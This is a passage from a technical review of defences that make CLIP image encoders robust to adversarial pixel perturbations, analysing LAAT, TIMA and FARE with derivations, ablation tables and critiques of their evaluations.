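4. Multiply every polar angle by the same factor, so that the largest becomes 90 degrees: $\tilde\theta_i=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_0}$.
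5. Undo the rotation from step 2.

If $\tilde a_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of text $i$ after the first rotation, the stretched text has the coordinates

$$\bar a_{i,1}=\cos\tilde\theta_i,\qquad \bar a_{i,j}=\tilde a_{i,j}\,\frac{\sin\tilde\theta_i}{\sin\theta_i}\quad(j\ge 2)$$

This is the version derived in the paper's supplement. The version in the main text has an extra factor in the first coordinate, which would generally make the vectors shorter than unit length. The algorithm stops at 90 degrees because text embeddings pushed into the other hemisphere could start to get closer together again.

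An example in three dimensions shows the effect. Four classes each lie 30 degrees from the centre, at azimuths (compass directions around the pole) of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With the pole as the first axis, the first two are

$$\mathbf{t}_1=(0.866,\;0.5,\;0),\qquad \mathbf{t}_2=(0.866,\;0,\;0.5)$$

Their cosine similarity is $0.866^2=0.75$. The largest polar angle is 30 degrees, so the algorithm triples every polar angle and does not change the azimuths. The new positions are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0. For two classes on opposite sides of the centre, the similarity falls from 0.5 to −1.

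On the CIFAR-100 class names, the algorithm lowered the mean cosine from 0.761 to 0.195 for the ViT-B/16 text encoder, and to between 0.199 and 0.253 for the other four. Li and colleagues say that classes close together before the expansion stay close after it, but this holds only roughly, because the algorithm stretches distances from the centre more than distances around it. Suppose a larger set of classes has the same centre and widest angle, with "cat" at 30 degrees from the centre and azimuth 0, a second class at 15 degrees and azimuth 0, and a third at 30 degrees and azimuth 40. Before the expansion, the second class is nearer to "cat", at 15 degrees against about 20. Afterwards, the third is nearer, at 40 degrees against 45. The centre and the widest angle also depend on the list of classes, so running the algorithm on a different list puts "cat" in a different place.

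### The training loss

The image encoder then trains on attacked images, with the expanded texts $\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k$ as fixed targets. Writing $\mathbf{r}$ for the scaled embedding of a clean image and $\mathbf{r}'$ for that of its attacked copy, the loss is $L_1+\alpha L_2$, with

$$L_1=-\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{r}'^\top\hat{\mathbf{t}}_y}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{r}'^\top\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k}},\qquad L_2=-\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{r}'$$

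$L_1$, the alignment cross-entropy, has the same form as TeCoA's loss but no temperature, which is equivalent to setting $\tau=1$. $L_2$, the smoothness loss, decreases as the embeddings of a clean image and its attacked copy become more similar, and it doesn't use the label. The attack during training maximises $L_1$ alone, and $\alpha$ is normally 1.

Earlier methods with fixed class vectors tended to use the plain cosine objective, which maximises $\mathbf{r}'^\top\hat{\mathbf{t}}_y$, rather than cross-entropy. Li and colleagues return to cross-entropy because it is less strict. The cosine objective pulls each image as close as possible to its class text, whereas cross-entropy only requires the image to be closer to that text than to the others. In their experiments, adding cross-entropy to a model trained with expanded texts reduced the mean similarity between images and their correct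 class texts from 0.455 to 0.205, but both clean and robust accuracy rose.

The decomposition $\mathbf{t}_k=\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}_k$ suggests a more specific reason. The cosine objective is $\mathbf{r}'^\top\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{r}'^\top\mathbf{d}_y$, and its first term is the same for every class. With CLIP's original texts, a network that gave every image the same embedding, at the centre of the cluster, would reach an average similarity of 0.87 without distinguishing between classes. In cross-entropy, the shared term cancels because it appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator. Even after the expansion, the centre has a mean similarity of about 0.45 to the 100 CIFAR class texts, almost the same as the 0.455 that Li and colleagues measured with the cosine objective. Much of the similarity they measured may therefore have come from the shared direction.

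The loss also omits the temperature, which is equivalent to setting $\tau=1$. With 100 expanded class texts, an image whose embedding exactly matches its class text's then gets a probability of only about 2%, so training keeps adjusting the embeddings of images that the model already classifies correctly. Li and colleagues found that smaller temperatures, such as the 0.07 used in several earlier works, made zero-shot robustness worse.

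### What each part contributes

Most of the paper's detailed tests use CIFAR-FS, which divides the CIFAR-100 classes into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Each test task uses five of the 20 unseen classes, so random guessing scores 20%. All attacks have a budget of 8/255. In the ablation, the cosine objective with CLIP's own texts reached 41.91% clean accuracy and 27.91% robust accuracy, while the full method reached 55.60% and 40.12%.

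An earlier version of the paper reports slightly different figures and tests the same changes on classes used in training. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Seen classes, clean | Seen classes, robust | New classes, clean | New classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine objective, original texts | 25.25% | 13.54% | 45.8% | 30.0% |
| Expanded texts | 45.71% | 23.37% | 45.7% | 32.5% |
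| Cross-entropy | 50.49% | 25.58% | 59.4% | 38.9% |
| Smoothness loss | 49.38% | 27.12% | 56.1% | 40.8% |

The expansion accounts for most of the improvement on seen classes, where the network must choose among 100. On new classes, it added only 2.5 points of robust accuracy and nothing to clean accuracy, while cross-entropy added 6.4 and 13.7 points respectively. The table has no row for cross-entropy with the original texts, so it doesn't show how much the expansion adds once the loss no longer depends on the shared direction.

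The smoothness loss improves robustness but reduces clean accuracy. On new classes, it raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3. Increasing the loss's weight, $\alpha$, does not always improve robustness further. When Li and colleagues combined the loss with AWP, a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 58.6% to 56.4% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

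LAAT also compares well with methods that use one example image of each new class. With a ResNet12 on CIFAR-FS, it reached 56.05% clean accuracy and 40.84% under PGD, against 48.13% and 39.29% for GR, the strongest one-shot method. On miniImageNet, a set of larger photographs, LAAT's clean accuracy was eight points higher than GR's, but its accuracy under PGD was only 30.22%, against 35.18% for GR. AutoAttack lowered LAAT's robust accuracy further, to 36.99% on CIFAR-FS and 25.18% on miniImageNet. LAAT's text encoder brings knowledge from CLIP's pre-training, so LAAT does not work from less information than the one-shot methods.

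That knowledge is supposed to carry robustness over to new classes. If an encoder learns to place attacked pictures of tables and lions correctly, it should also do so for chairs and tigers, whose texts lie nearby. To test this, Li and colleagues used the 20 groups of related classes in CIFAR-100, such as fruit and vegetables, and measured how highly each text encoder ranks a class's own group among its neighbours. The ViT-B/16 text encoder did best on this measure and also produced the image model with the highest robust accuracy, 40.8%. But the ViT-B/32 text encoder grouped related classes better than either ResNet-based one, and its image model had the lowest robust accuracy of the five, 38.2%. Robust accuracy varied by only 2.6 points across the five models, so the evidence for the link is weak.

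### Spacing and the margin

The geometric argument for spreading the texts has a sound starting point. For an image embedding of length one, the margin can't exceed the distance between the text of the correct class and that of its rival:

$$\max_{\|\mathbf{r}\|=1}\mathbf{r}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)=\|\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(\mathbf{t}_y,\mathbf{t}_k)}$$

This limit is about 0.69 at a cosine of 0.761 and about 1.27 at a cosine of 0.195, so the expansion allows margins up to 1.8 times as large.

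But an attack that shifts the image embedding by $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ can change the margin by at most $\|\Delta\mathbf{r}\|$ times the same distance between the texts, so moving the texts apart raises both limits in the same proportion. In the four-class example, an image at $(r_1,r_2,r_3)$ has a margin between the first two classes of $0.5\,(r_2-r_3)$ before the expansion and $r_2-r_3$ after it. Every margin doubles without changing sign, for clean and attacked images alike. For a fixed image encoder, the expanded texts in this example therefore give the same predictions and robust accuracy as the original texts.

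A high mean cosine is therefore weak evidence of fragility. Adding the same vector to every class text embedding adds the same amount to every score $\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{t}_k$, so it can change the mean cosine a great deal without changing the ranking of the classes. Chowers and colleagues prove the corresponding result for nearest neighbours when the added vector is at right angles to the differences between the text embeddings. The embeddings then still have equal lengths, so cosine similarity gives the same ranking too. In their experiments with several CLIP-type models, such a shift left zero-shot accuracy unchanged.

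Shifting all the text embeddings by the same vector can still affect another kind of robustness. The same paper proves that moving the texts towards the images makes predictions more stable under random noise in the text embeddings, because this noise tilts the decision boundary, and a tilt moves the boundary further at points that are further away. In its experiments, predictions were also more stable when the embeddings were rounded, and accuracy on rephrased texts improved. A pixel attack, however, moves only the image embedding, and its effect on the margin depends only on the difference between two text embeddings, which a common shift does not change.

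If the expansion helps against pixel attacks, it must therefore do so mainly by changing what the image encoder learns. It has a clear reason to help with the cosine objective, because it shrinks the shared part that rewards the encoder for ignoring the class. The experiment that barely converged used that objective, but TeCoA uses cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't establish that close texts cause TeCoA's weakness at 8/255. In the four-class example, the expansion under cross-entropy would have the same effect as halving the temperature, and Li and colleagues found that lowering the temperature was harmful.

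However, real class texts don't all lie at the same angle from the centre, so the expansion also changes their relative positions, which could help or hurt. Some evidence suggests that spacing can help under cross-entropy. In *TIMA*, Ma and colleagues added a different spacing rule to TeCoA, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 7.06% to 23.62%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

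### Larger models and the missing clean accuracy

Li and colleagues also trained larger networks on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on other datasets without further training. Their ViT-B/16 model classified 49.41% of attacked images correctly on STL10, which has ten classes, but only 7.32% on CIFAR-100. They suspect CIFAR-100's low resolution is responsible, since its images are 32 pixels wide and must be enlarged to 224.

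The table with these results gives no clean accuracy. The earlier version of the paper does, for four datasets, including two that are common in zero-shot research (aPY and AwA2) and one of objects cut out of larger photographs (COCO Objects). These are its results for ViT-B/16, with 20 rounds of PGD at 8/255:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.75% | 7.11% |
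| aPY | 32 | 63.75% | 34.97% |
| AwA2 | 50 | 59.04% | 26.21% |
| COCO Objects | 80 | 48.59% | 20.61% |

LAAT takes only the class text embeddings from CLIP, not the image encoder, so these figures do not show how much LAAT reduces CLIP's clean accuracy. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues trained the ImageNet models from scratch for 110 passes through the data. Their clean accuracy of 30.75% on CIFAR-100 is about half the 62.32% that *TIMA* reports for undefended CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder. Some of that gap must come from the training data, since ImageNet is a tiny fraction of the size of CLIP's pre-training set. Isolating LAAT's effect would require training the same networks on clean ImageNet images with the same class texts.

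Ma and colleagues compared LAAT directly with CLIP by applying it to CLIP's own ViT-B/32 encoder. Average clean accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 67.76% to 47.78%. They think this happened because the expansion disturbs the semantic relationships between classes.

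## Spacing classes while preserving their meaning: TIMA

Ma and colleagues argue that LAAT's expansion harms the meaning of the class text embeddings, and they designed TIMA (text-image mutual awareness) to spread the embeddings without that harm. The method learns new positions for the class texts and penalises changes to CLIP's predictions on clean images. It also trains the image encoder with a stricter loss than TeCoA's. *TIMA* first appeared in 2024, and a substantially revised version followed in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

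### What Ma and colleagues observed

Ma and colleagues begin their objection to LAAT with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In CLIP's original embedding space, "cat" lies close to "dog", and "car" to "truck". They plotted the similarities after LAAT's expansion and found that these relationships had weakened, both among the class texts and between the texts and clean images.

The other two observations concern TeCoA and use a margin with the sign reversed. For an attacked image $x'$ of class $y$,

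$$\gamma=\max_{k\ne y}s(x',t_k)-s(x',t_y)$$

so a positive $\gamma$ is an error, and a good defence makes $\gamma$ as low as possible. Ma and colleagues trained TeCoA at 1/255 and compared each image's $\gamma$ at that budget with its $\gamma$ at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The larger budgets raised $\gamma$ by an amount that stayed roughly constant throughout training. They conclude that if training pushes $\gamma$ far enough below zero at 1/255, many images will remain on the right side of the boundary at 8/255 too.

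They support this with a bound. If the encoder is smooth, raising the budget from $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_2$ changes $\gamma$ by an amount $\Delta\gamma$ with

$$\big|\Delta\gamma-(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)\,\|\nabla\gamma\|\big|\le\frac{K}{2}\,(\varepsilon_2^2-\varepsilon_1^2)$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The bound also exposes a gap in the argument. The shift depends on the size of the gradient, and a loss that lowers $\gamma$ may enlarge the gradient as well, just as spreading the texts can double every margin and also double the effect of every attack. A shift that stays constant while TeCoA trains need not stay the same under a different loss.

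The remaining observation is a correlation of −0.685 between $\gamma$ at 8/255 and the cosine similarity between the texts for the correct class and the most confusing one. With $\gamma$ defined as above, this means that the wrong class tends to win by less when the two classes are more similar. Ma and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as showing that attacks do the most damage between similar classes, and Xu and Sun repeat this reading. With the usual sign of the margin, the correlation is +0.685.

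Geometry probably accounts for much of this correlation. The size of $\gamma$ can't exceed the distance between the two texts, which is 1 at a cosine of 0.5 but only 0.45 at a cosine of 0.9. At 8/255 TeCoA misclassifies most images, so most values of $\gamma$ are positive, and they must shrink towards zero as the texts get closer. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about how often each kind of mistake occurs. TeCoA may still misclassify attacked images of cats as dogs far more often than as trucks.

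### Learning where to put the class texts

TIMA's loss for the text side has two terms. Let $\mathbf{t}_j$ be the adjusted text embedding of class $j$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the original CLIP gives to class $j$ for the clean image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ the probability after replacing the original texts with the adjusted ones. Then

$$L_{text}=\sum_j\left[\sum_{k\ne j}\frac{1}{1+\|\mathbf{t}_j-\mathbf{t}_k\|^2}+\sum_i p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}\right]$$

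The first term is the hyperspherical energy, which treats the texts as mutually repelling charges on a sphere and falls as they spread out. For unit vectors with cosine $c$, each pair contributes $1/(3-2c)$, which is 0.83 at $c=0.9$ and 0.33 at $c=0$. The same small reduction in cosine lowers the energy about six times as much at 0.9 as at 0, so the closest pairs are pushed apart most strongly.

The second term preserves the original predictions by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the texts are adjusted. Both sets of probabilities use the frozen image encoder, so only the texts can make them differ. Suppose a cat photograph has similarities of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", and the adjustment doubles the gap from 0.03 to 0.06. The prediction is still "cat", but its probability rises from about 95% to 99.8%, and the divergence rises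 from zero to about 0.1. The term therefore penalises simply enlarging all the differences between texts, which is roughly what LAAT's expansion does.

The divergence still leaves the text embeddings some freedom. As long as their lengths stay the same, the probabilities don't change if all of them move by the same vector, or if one moves at right angles to every training image's embedding. The energy term can use these directions to separate the texts without increasing the divergence. However, the divergence covers only the training classes. TIMA adjusts the text encoder along with the image encoder, so the names of new classes also pass through a changed text encoder, and nothing in the loss directly constrains their embeddings.

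### The margin that the image loss demands

TeCoA's loss puts the boundary between two classes where the image is equally similar to both texts. TIMA moves the boundary by subtracting a penalty $M_k$ from each similarity:

$$L_{image}=-\log\frac{e^{(s(x',t_y)-M_y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(s(x',t_k)-M_k)/\tau}},\qquad M_k=\begin{cases}m\,c_{yk} & \text{if } s_0(x,t_k)\ge\eta\,s_0(x,t_y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

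Here $c_{yk}$ is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of classes $y$ and $k$, and $s_0$ is the similarity between the clean image and a class text under the frozen original CLIP. The factor $m$ is 0.10. The threshold $\eta$ is 0.95, so a wrong class counts as confusable if its $s_0$ is at least 95% of the correct class's.

The correct class always passes this test, and its cosine with itself is 1, so $M_y=m$. The boundary lies where the two penalised similarities are equal, which gives the margin the loss demands:

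$$s(x',t_y)-s(x',t_k)=m-M_k=\begin{cases}m\,(1-c_{yk}) & \text{for a confusable class}\\ m & \text{for any other class}\end{cases}$$

With $m=0.10$, the image must be closer to its own text than to a confusable rival text by 0.01 if the two texts have a cosine of 0.9, and by 0.05 if the cosine is 0.5. If the rival isn't confusable, the margin is 0.10. The loss divides these margins by a temperature of 0.01, so they multiply the rival's weight in the softmax by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000 respectively.

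The printed formula penalises every image, then reduces the required separation for confusable classes. Ma and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that the rule imposes "a larger separation for more semantically similar classes" and penalises only samples that are easy to confuse. Under the formula, the threshold in the cat example is 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.266, so "dog", at 0.25, is not confusable and must stay 0.10 behind. A class at 0.27 with a text cosine of 0.9 would have to stay only 0.01 behind.

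A misprint is unlikely, since a separate equation in the paper gives the same margin, $m(1-c_{yk})$. To match the description, the loss would have to add $m\,c_{yk}$ to the similarity of each confusable wrong class and leave the correct class's similarity unchanged. The margin would then be 0.09 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.5. The printed formula fits the measured correlation. If $\gamma$ is largest between dissimilar classes, a margin proportional to $1-c_{yk}$ compensates most where the deficit is greatest. The formula also fits the name used in the 2024 version of *TIMA*, "text-distance adaptive margin". Most likely, Ma and colleagues trained with the printed formula and described it wrongly, though only their training code could confirm this.

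The rule's dependence on similarity may not matter much. Accuracy stayed stable in TIMA's tests with $\eta$ between 0.85 and 0.95. At 0.85, the threshold in the example drops to 0.238, "dog" becomes confusable, and the required margin falls from 0.10 to perhaps 0.02. If changes of that size barely affect the results, a single fixed margin for all classes might work about as well, but the ablation doesn't include one.

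### Accuracy on 14 datasets

For the main comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet with each method, using two PGD steps at 1/255. They then tested the models at the training perturbation budget and at eight times that budget.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.76% | 8.37% | 6.57% |
| TeCoA | 53.81% | 28.00% | 8.35% |
| PMG-AFT | 56.23% | 29.89% | 5.43% |
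| LAAT | 47.78% | 26.05% | 11.70% |
| TIMA | 59.31% | 32.69% | 21.65% |

TIMA has the highest accuracy of the four defences in every column, and its lead is largest at 8/255. CLIP's clean average looks like an arithmetic error, because the 14 figures behind it average 66.33%. With that average, TIMA's loss of clean accuracy would be 7.0 points instead of 8.5. But one of the 14 datasets is Tiny-ImageNet itself, where TIMA gains 17 points. On the other 13, clean accuracy falls from 66.8% with CLIP to 57.9% with TIMA, a loss of 8.9 points, compared with 11.7 for PMG-AFT, 14.7 for TeCoA and 21.1 for LAAT.

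LAAT falls furthest behind TeCoA on datasets whose classes resemble each other. On Caltech-256, a collection of varied objects, it scores 68.73%, close to TeCoA's 69.08%. On pets it scores 51.21% against TeCoA's 75.33%, on flowers 29.68% against 40.82%, and on textures 18.14% against 29.73%. This pattern fits the objection about lost meaning, but it could also arise because the expansion depends on the class list. Dozens of pet breeds form a tighter cluster than 200 assorted objects, so the expansion stretches them more. If the test classes get their own expansion, their text embeddings may therefore land far from where the image encoder learned to place such images.

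The comparison may also have put LAAT at a disadvantage, because low temperatures make it less robust on new classes. The 2024 version of *TIMA* reports that the main experiments ran all methods at a temperature of 0.01. In a separate test at a temperature of 1, TIMA still had higher clean and robust accuracy than the other methods.

A larger training set reduces the loss of clean accuracy. In the 2024 version, TIMA fine-tuned on the full ImageNet reached a clean accuracy of 64.37% over ten datasets, 3.0 points below CLIP. But two of the ten are ImageNet itself and Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures come from ImageNet. On the other eight, TIMA lost 6.0 points, compared with 10.0 for TeCoA.

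### Separating the text side from the image side

The 2024 version also has the most useful test of the objection to LAAT, because it combines different ways of placing the class texts with different image losses. All models in this table were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and the averages cover ten datasets.

| Class texts | Image loss | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | TeCoA | 54.55% | 30.87% | 7.87% |
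| LAAT's expansion | LAAT | 47.46% | 31.28% | 11.58% |
| TIMA's spacing | TeCoA | 54.74% | 31.04% | 12.24% |
| Original | TIMA | 58.97% | 32.49% | 19.45% |
| LAAT's expansion | TIMA added to LAAT | 55.84% | 32.25% | 21.66% |
| TIMA's spacing | TIMA | 59.32% | 33.17% | 22.64% |

Both kinds of spacing add about four points of robust accuracy at 8/255 and almost nothing at 1/255. LAAT lowers clean accuracy by seven points, whereas TIMA's spacing doesn't lower it. LAAT's expansion still lowers it by three points when combined with TIMA's image loss. So LAAT's gain in robustness at 8/255 doesn't require its drop in clean accuracy, and Ma and colleagues are right that spacing the classes more gently avoids that drop.

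The image side contributes more than either kind of spacing. Without any change to the texts, it raises accuracy at 8/255 from 7.87% to 19.45% and clean accuracy by 4.4 points. The margin may not be the only cause, because the image loss in the 2024 version also contains a distillation term. This term pulls the class probabilities of an attacked image towards those that the original CLIP gives for the clean image. PMG-AFT does something similar, but here the attack cannot corrupt the target.

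The 2026 version of *TIMA* tests the margin without that term. These are averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of ten everyday classes) and ImageNet, calculated from the individual results:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.3% | 13.4% |
| With the text side | 64.8% | 23.1% |
| With the margin | 66.9% | 32.2% |
| With both (TIMA) | 70.6% | 32.7% |

The margin alone accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness. Adding the text side raises clean accuracy by 3.7 points but accuracy under attack at 8/255 by only half a point. It makes the model less robust on two of the four datasets, with accuracy under attack falling from 17.44% to 14.38% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.77% to 10.21% on ImageNet. Spacing the texts was meant to make the model more robust, but in the full method it mainly improves clean accuracy.

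### Training without attacked images

Ma and colleagues also trained a model with TIMA on clean images only. Averaged over the 14 datasets, it correctly classified 11.72% of images attacked at 1/255, compared with 0.87% for a model trained on the same clean images with TeCoA's loss. They attribute this robustness to the method's design.

However, undefended CLIP scores 8.37% under what appears to be the same attack. Compared with CLIP, the gain is 3.4 points, not 10.9, and on Caltech-101 the clean-trained TIMA model is less robust than CLIP (19.57% against 28.99%). TeCoA's low score mainly shows that ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP more fragile under this attack.

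Most of TIMA's loss of clean accuracy comes from training on attacked images. On the 13 datasets other than Tiny-ImageNet, CLIP averages 66.8%, TIMA trained on clean images 65.0%, and TIMA trained on attacked images 57.9%. The margin, the movement of the texts and fine-tuning on a small dataset therefore lower accuracy by 1.8 points in total, and training on attacked images lowers it by another 7.1. The same change from clean to attacked images lowers TeCoA's accuracy by 10.6 points, so TIMA loses about a third less from adversarial training.

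### The strength of the attack

The attack used for the 8/255 figures was plainly too weak against at least one model. Undefended CLIP keeps 31.43% accuracy on STL-10 at that budget, although it should have almost none. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), Xing, Zhao and Sebe attacked the same kind of encoder with ten steps of PGD, which reduced its STL-10 accuracy to 11.0% at 1/255. At 4/255, its average accuracy over 16 datasets was 0.09%.

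Two other results in the TIMA table support this. Undefended CLIP's accuracy rises from 3.95% to 10.10% on food and from 2.72% to 4.91% on pets when the attack budget grows from 1/255 to 8/255. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so accuracy can't rise with the budget if the attack finds the worst change. PMG-AFT's average at 8/255 is also lower than undefended CLIP's.

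The step size may be part of the cause. In the 2024 version, PGD takes ten steps of 1/255. Starting from the original image, it needs eight of them to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget, which leaves little opportunity to search. In that version, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers TIMA's average only from 23.16% to 22.64%.

The figures for the baselines look more believable than those for undefended CLIP. At 4/255, the 2024 version gives 9.15% for TeCoA and 6.68% for PMG-AFT, while *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports 6.51% and 7.03% over a different list of datasets. Those independent results don't include TIMA, whose figure at 4/255 is more than twice as high as either baseline's.

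The 2024 version does report AutoAttack at 1/255, for models fine-tuned on ImageNet and averaged over ten datasets:

| Method | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.51% | 0.84% |
| TeCoA | 41.93% | 41.05% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.77% | 42.44% |
| LAAT | 35.43% | 34.34% |
| TIMA | 46.41% | 44.54% |

AutoAttack removes most of undefended CLIP's apparent robustness. On STL-10, for example, accuracy drops from 35.40% to 2.93%. TIMA loses less than two points and keeps a lead of 2.1 points over PMG-AFT and 3.5 over TeCoA. Its advantage at the perturbation budget used in training is therefore real but small, at least for the 2024 version of the method.

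That result doesn't confirm the ten-point lead over LAAT at 8/255. TIMA's loss encourages wide margins, which make a model's predictions more confident and can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Some of TIMA's accuracy at 8/255 could therefore be due to the attack failing. AutoAttack includes a margin-based loss that avoids this problem, so running AutoAttack at 8/255 would be a much better test than running more steps of the same PGD.

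## Keeping embeddings near their original positions: FARE and LEAF

PMG-AFT and TIMA limit the damage to CLIP's zero-shot ability by keeping its probabilities for the training classes close to the original ones, but this does not protect its probabilities for new classes. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) instead keeps the image embedding close to its original position, without using labels or class names. LEAF, a later method by some of the same researchers, does the same for the text encoder.

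### The FARE loss

FARE keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original image encoder beside the encoder $f$ in training. For each training image $x$, the loss is

$$L_{FARE}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the altered image $z$ whose embedding lies furthest from the original embedding of the clean image $x$, and the weight update then brings the embedding of $z$ closer to that original. The loss has no separate term for clean images. It doesn't need one because $z=x$ is a permitted choice, so the squared distance for the clean image can never exceed the loss. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would map the clean image and all its permitted alterations to CLIP's original embedding of the clean image.

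FARE measures the distance between embeddings without normalising their lengths, so unlike TeCoA it preserves length as well as direction. It could train on any collection of images, and Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. The exact measure of distance seems unimportant, since the results hardly changed when they replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences.

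### How far a similarity can change

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small movement of the image embedding can change its cosine similarity to a text only slightly. With $s$ for the similarity under the new encoder and $s_0$ for the similarity under the original,

$$|s(x,t)-s_0(x,t)|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|f(x)\|}\right)\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|$$

A cosine similarity is the inner product of two unit vectors, so the change can't exceed the distance between the two normalised image embeddings. We can get from one to the other in two steps, first replacing $f_0(x)$ with $f(x)$ while still dividing by $\|f_0(x)\|$, then dividing by $\|f(x)\|$ instead. Each step covers at most the drift $\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|$ divided by $\|f_0(x)\|$, which gives the factor of 2. Changing the divisor first gives the other half of the bound, with $\|f(x)\|$ in the denominator.

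If an embedding has length 10 and drifts by 1, its cosine similarity to any other embedding can change by at most 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. The true limit is about 0.1, because a drift of 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by at most 5.7 degrees.

The text $t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every sentence, including the names of classes that ImageNet lacks. This is how FARE protects those classes. The proof also doesn't require both encoders to receive the same image, so the same inequality limits the effect of an attack when the new encoder receives the attacked image $z$ instead of $x$.

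Still, the theorem supports the method without guaranteeing that predictions stay the same. The cat photograph in the earlier example has a margin of 0.03, so a change of 0.1 could easily reverse its prediction. On ImageNet validation images, FARE trained at 2/255 had a mean squared drift of 32.7 without any attack, or a distance of about 5.7. At that distance, the theorem would limit the change to 0.03 only if the embedding had a length of about 380, far more than CLIP's embeddings have.

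TeCoA trained at 2/255 had a mean squared drift of 236.9 on the same clean images, seven times FARE's. Under attack at 4/255, the mean squared drift was 903.8 for undefended CLIP, 301.9 for TeCoA and 103.9 for FARE. TeCoA's drift on clean images was therefore larger than FARE's drift under attack.

### Zero-shot accuracy

The main comparison uses the larger ViT-L/14 encoder and the two PGD-based members of AutoAttack. The unseen columns average 13 datasets.

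| Encoder | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% |
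| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |

When trained with the same perturbation size, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on unseen datasets. But when both are trained at 2/255, FARE is 6.5 points less robust to attacks at 4/255, so its higher clean accuracy comes partly from giving up robustness. Comparing models with similar clean accuracy is more informative. FARE trained at 4/255 is 1.1 points more accurate than TeCoA trained at 2/255 on clean images, 2.3 points more accurate under attacks at 2/255, and 5.4 points more accurate under attacks at 4/255.

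Some of that lead comes from PCAM, the two-class medical dataset. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a model would score by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE still leads on all three measures, by 1.3, 1.6 and 3.1 points.

On ImageNet itself, TeCoA is more accurate than FARE in every comparison at the same training budget, mainly because it learns from the labels. Labels let TeCoA widen the margins between classes, whereas FARE can at best reproduce CLIP's margins, many of which are thin. Suppose the text embeddings for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.761, the average that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100. An attack can then erase a margin of 0.03 by turning the image embedding only 2.5 degrees along the line between the two text embeddings. FARE also penalises drift equally in all directions,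 including those that don't affect any classification, while TeCoA concentrates on the directions that separate the training classes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, make the related criticism that matching clean and attacked features does too little against attacks aimed at the alignment between image and text.

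The benefit on unseen data is very uneven. FARE trained at 2/255 scores 70.5% on cars and 70.6% on flowers, compared with TeCoA's 50.1% and 51.8%. On satellite images it scores 25.4%, far below CLIP's 62.6% and slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. This drop probably occurs because FARE trains only on ImageNet photographs. The theorem covers every text, but a small drift on those photographs doesn't ensure a small drift on satellite images, and Schlarmann and colleagues measured the drift only on ImageNet.

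### Replacing the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Because FARE leaves the embeddings roughly where they were, its encoder can replace the original one in LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without changes to the rest of the system. Schlarmann and colleagues made this swap in both and attacked each complete system, targeting its written output. The table shows averages over the same four captioning and question-answering tasks as the earlier TeCoA results. These averages aren't percentages, because captioning scores measure how closely the output matches human captions and can exceed 100.

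| Image encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
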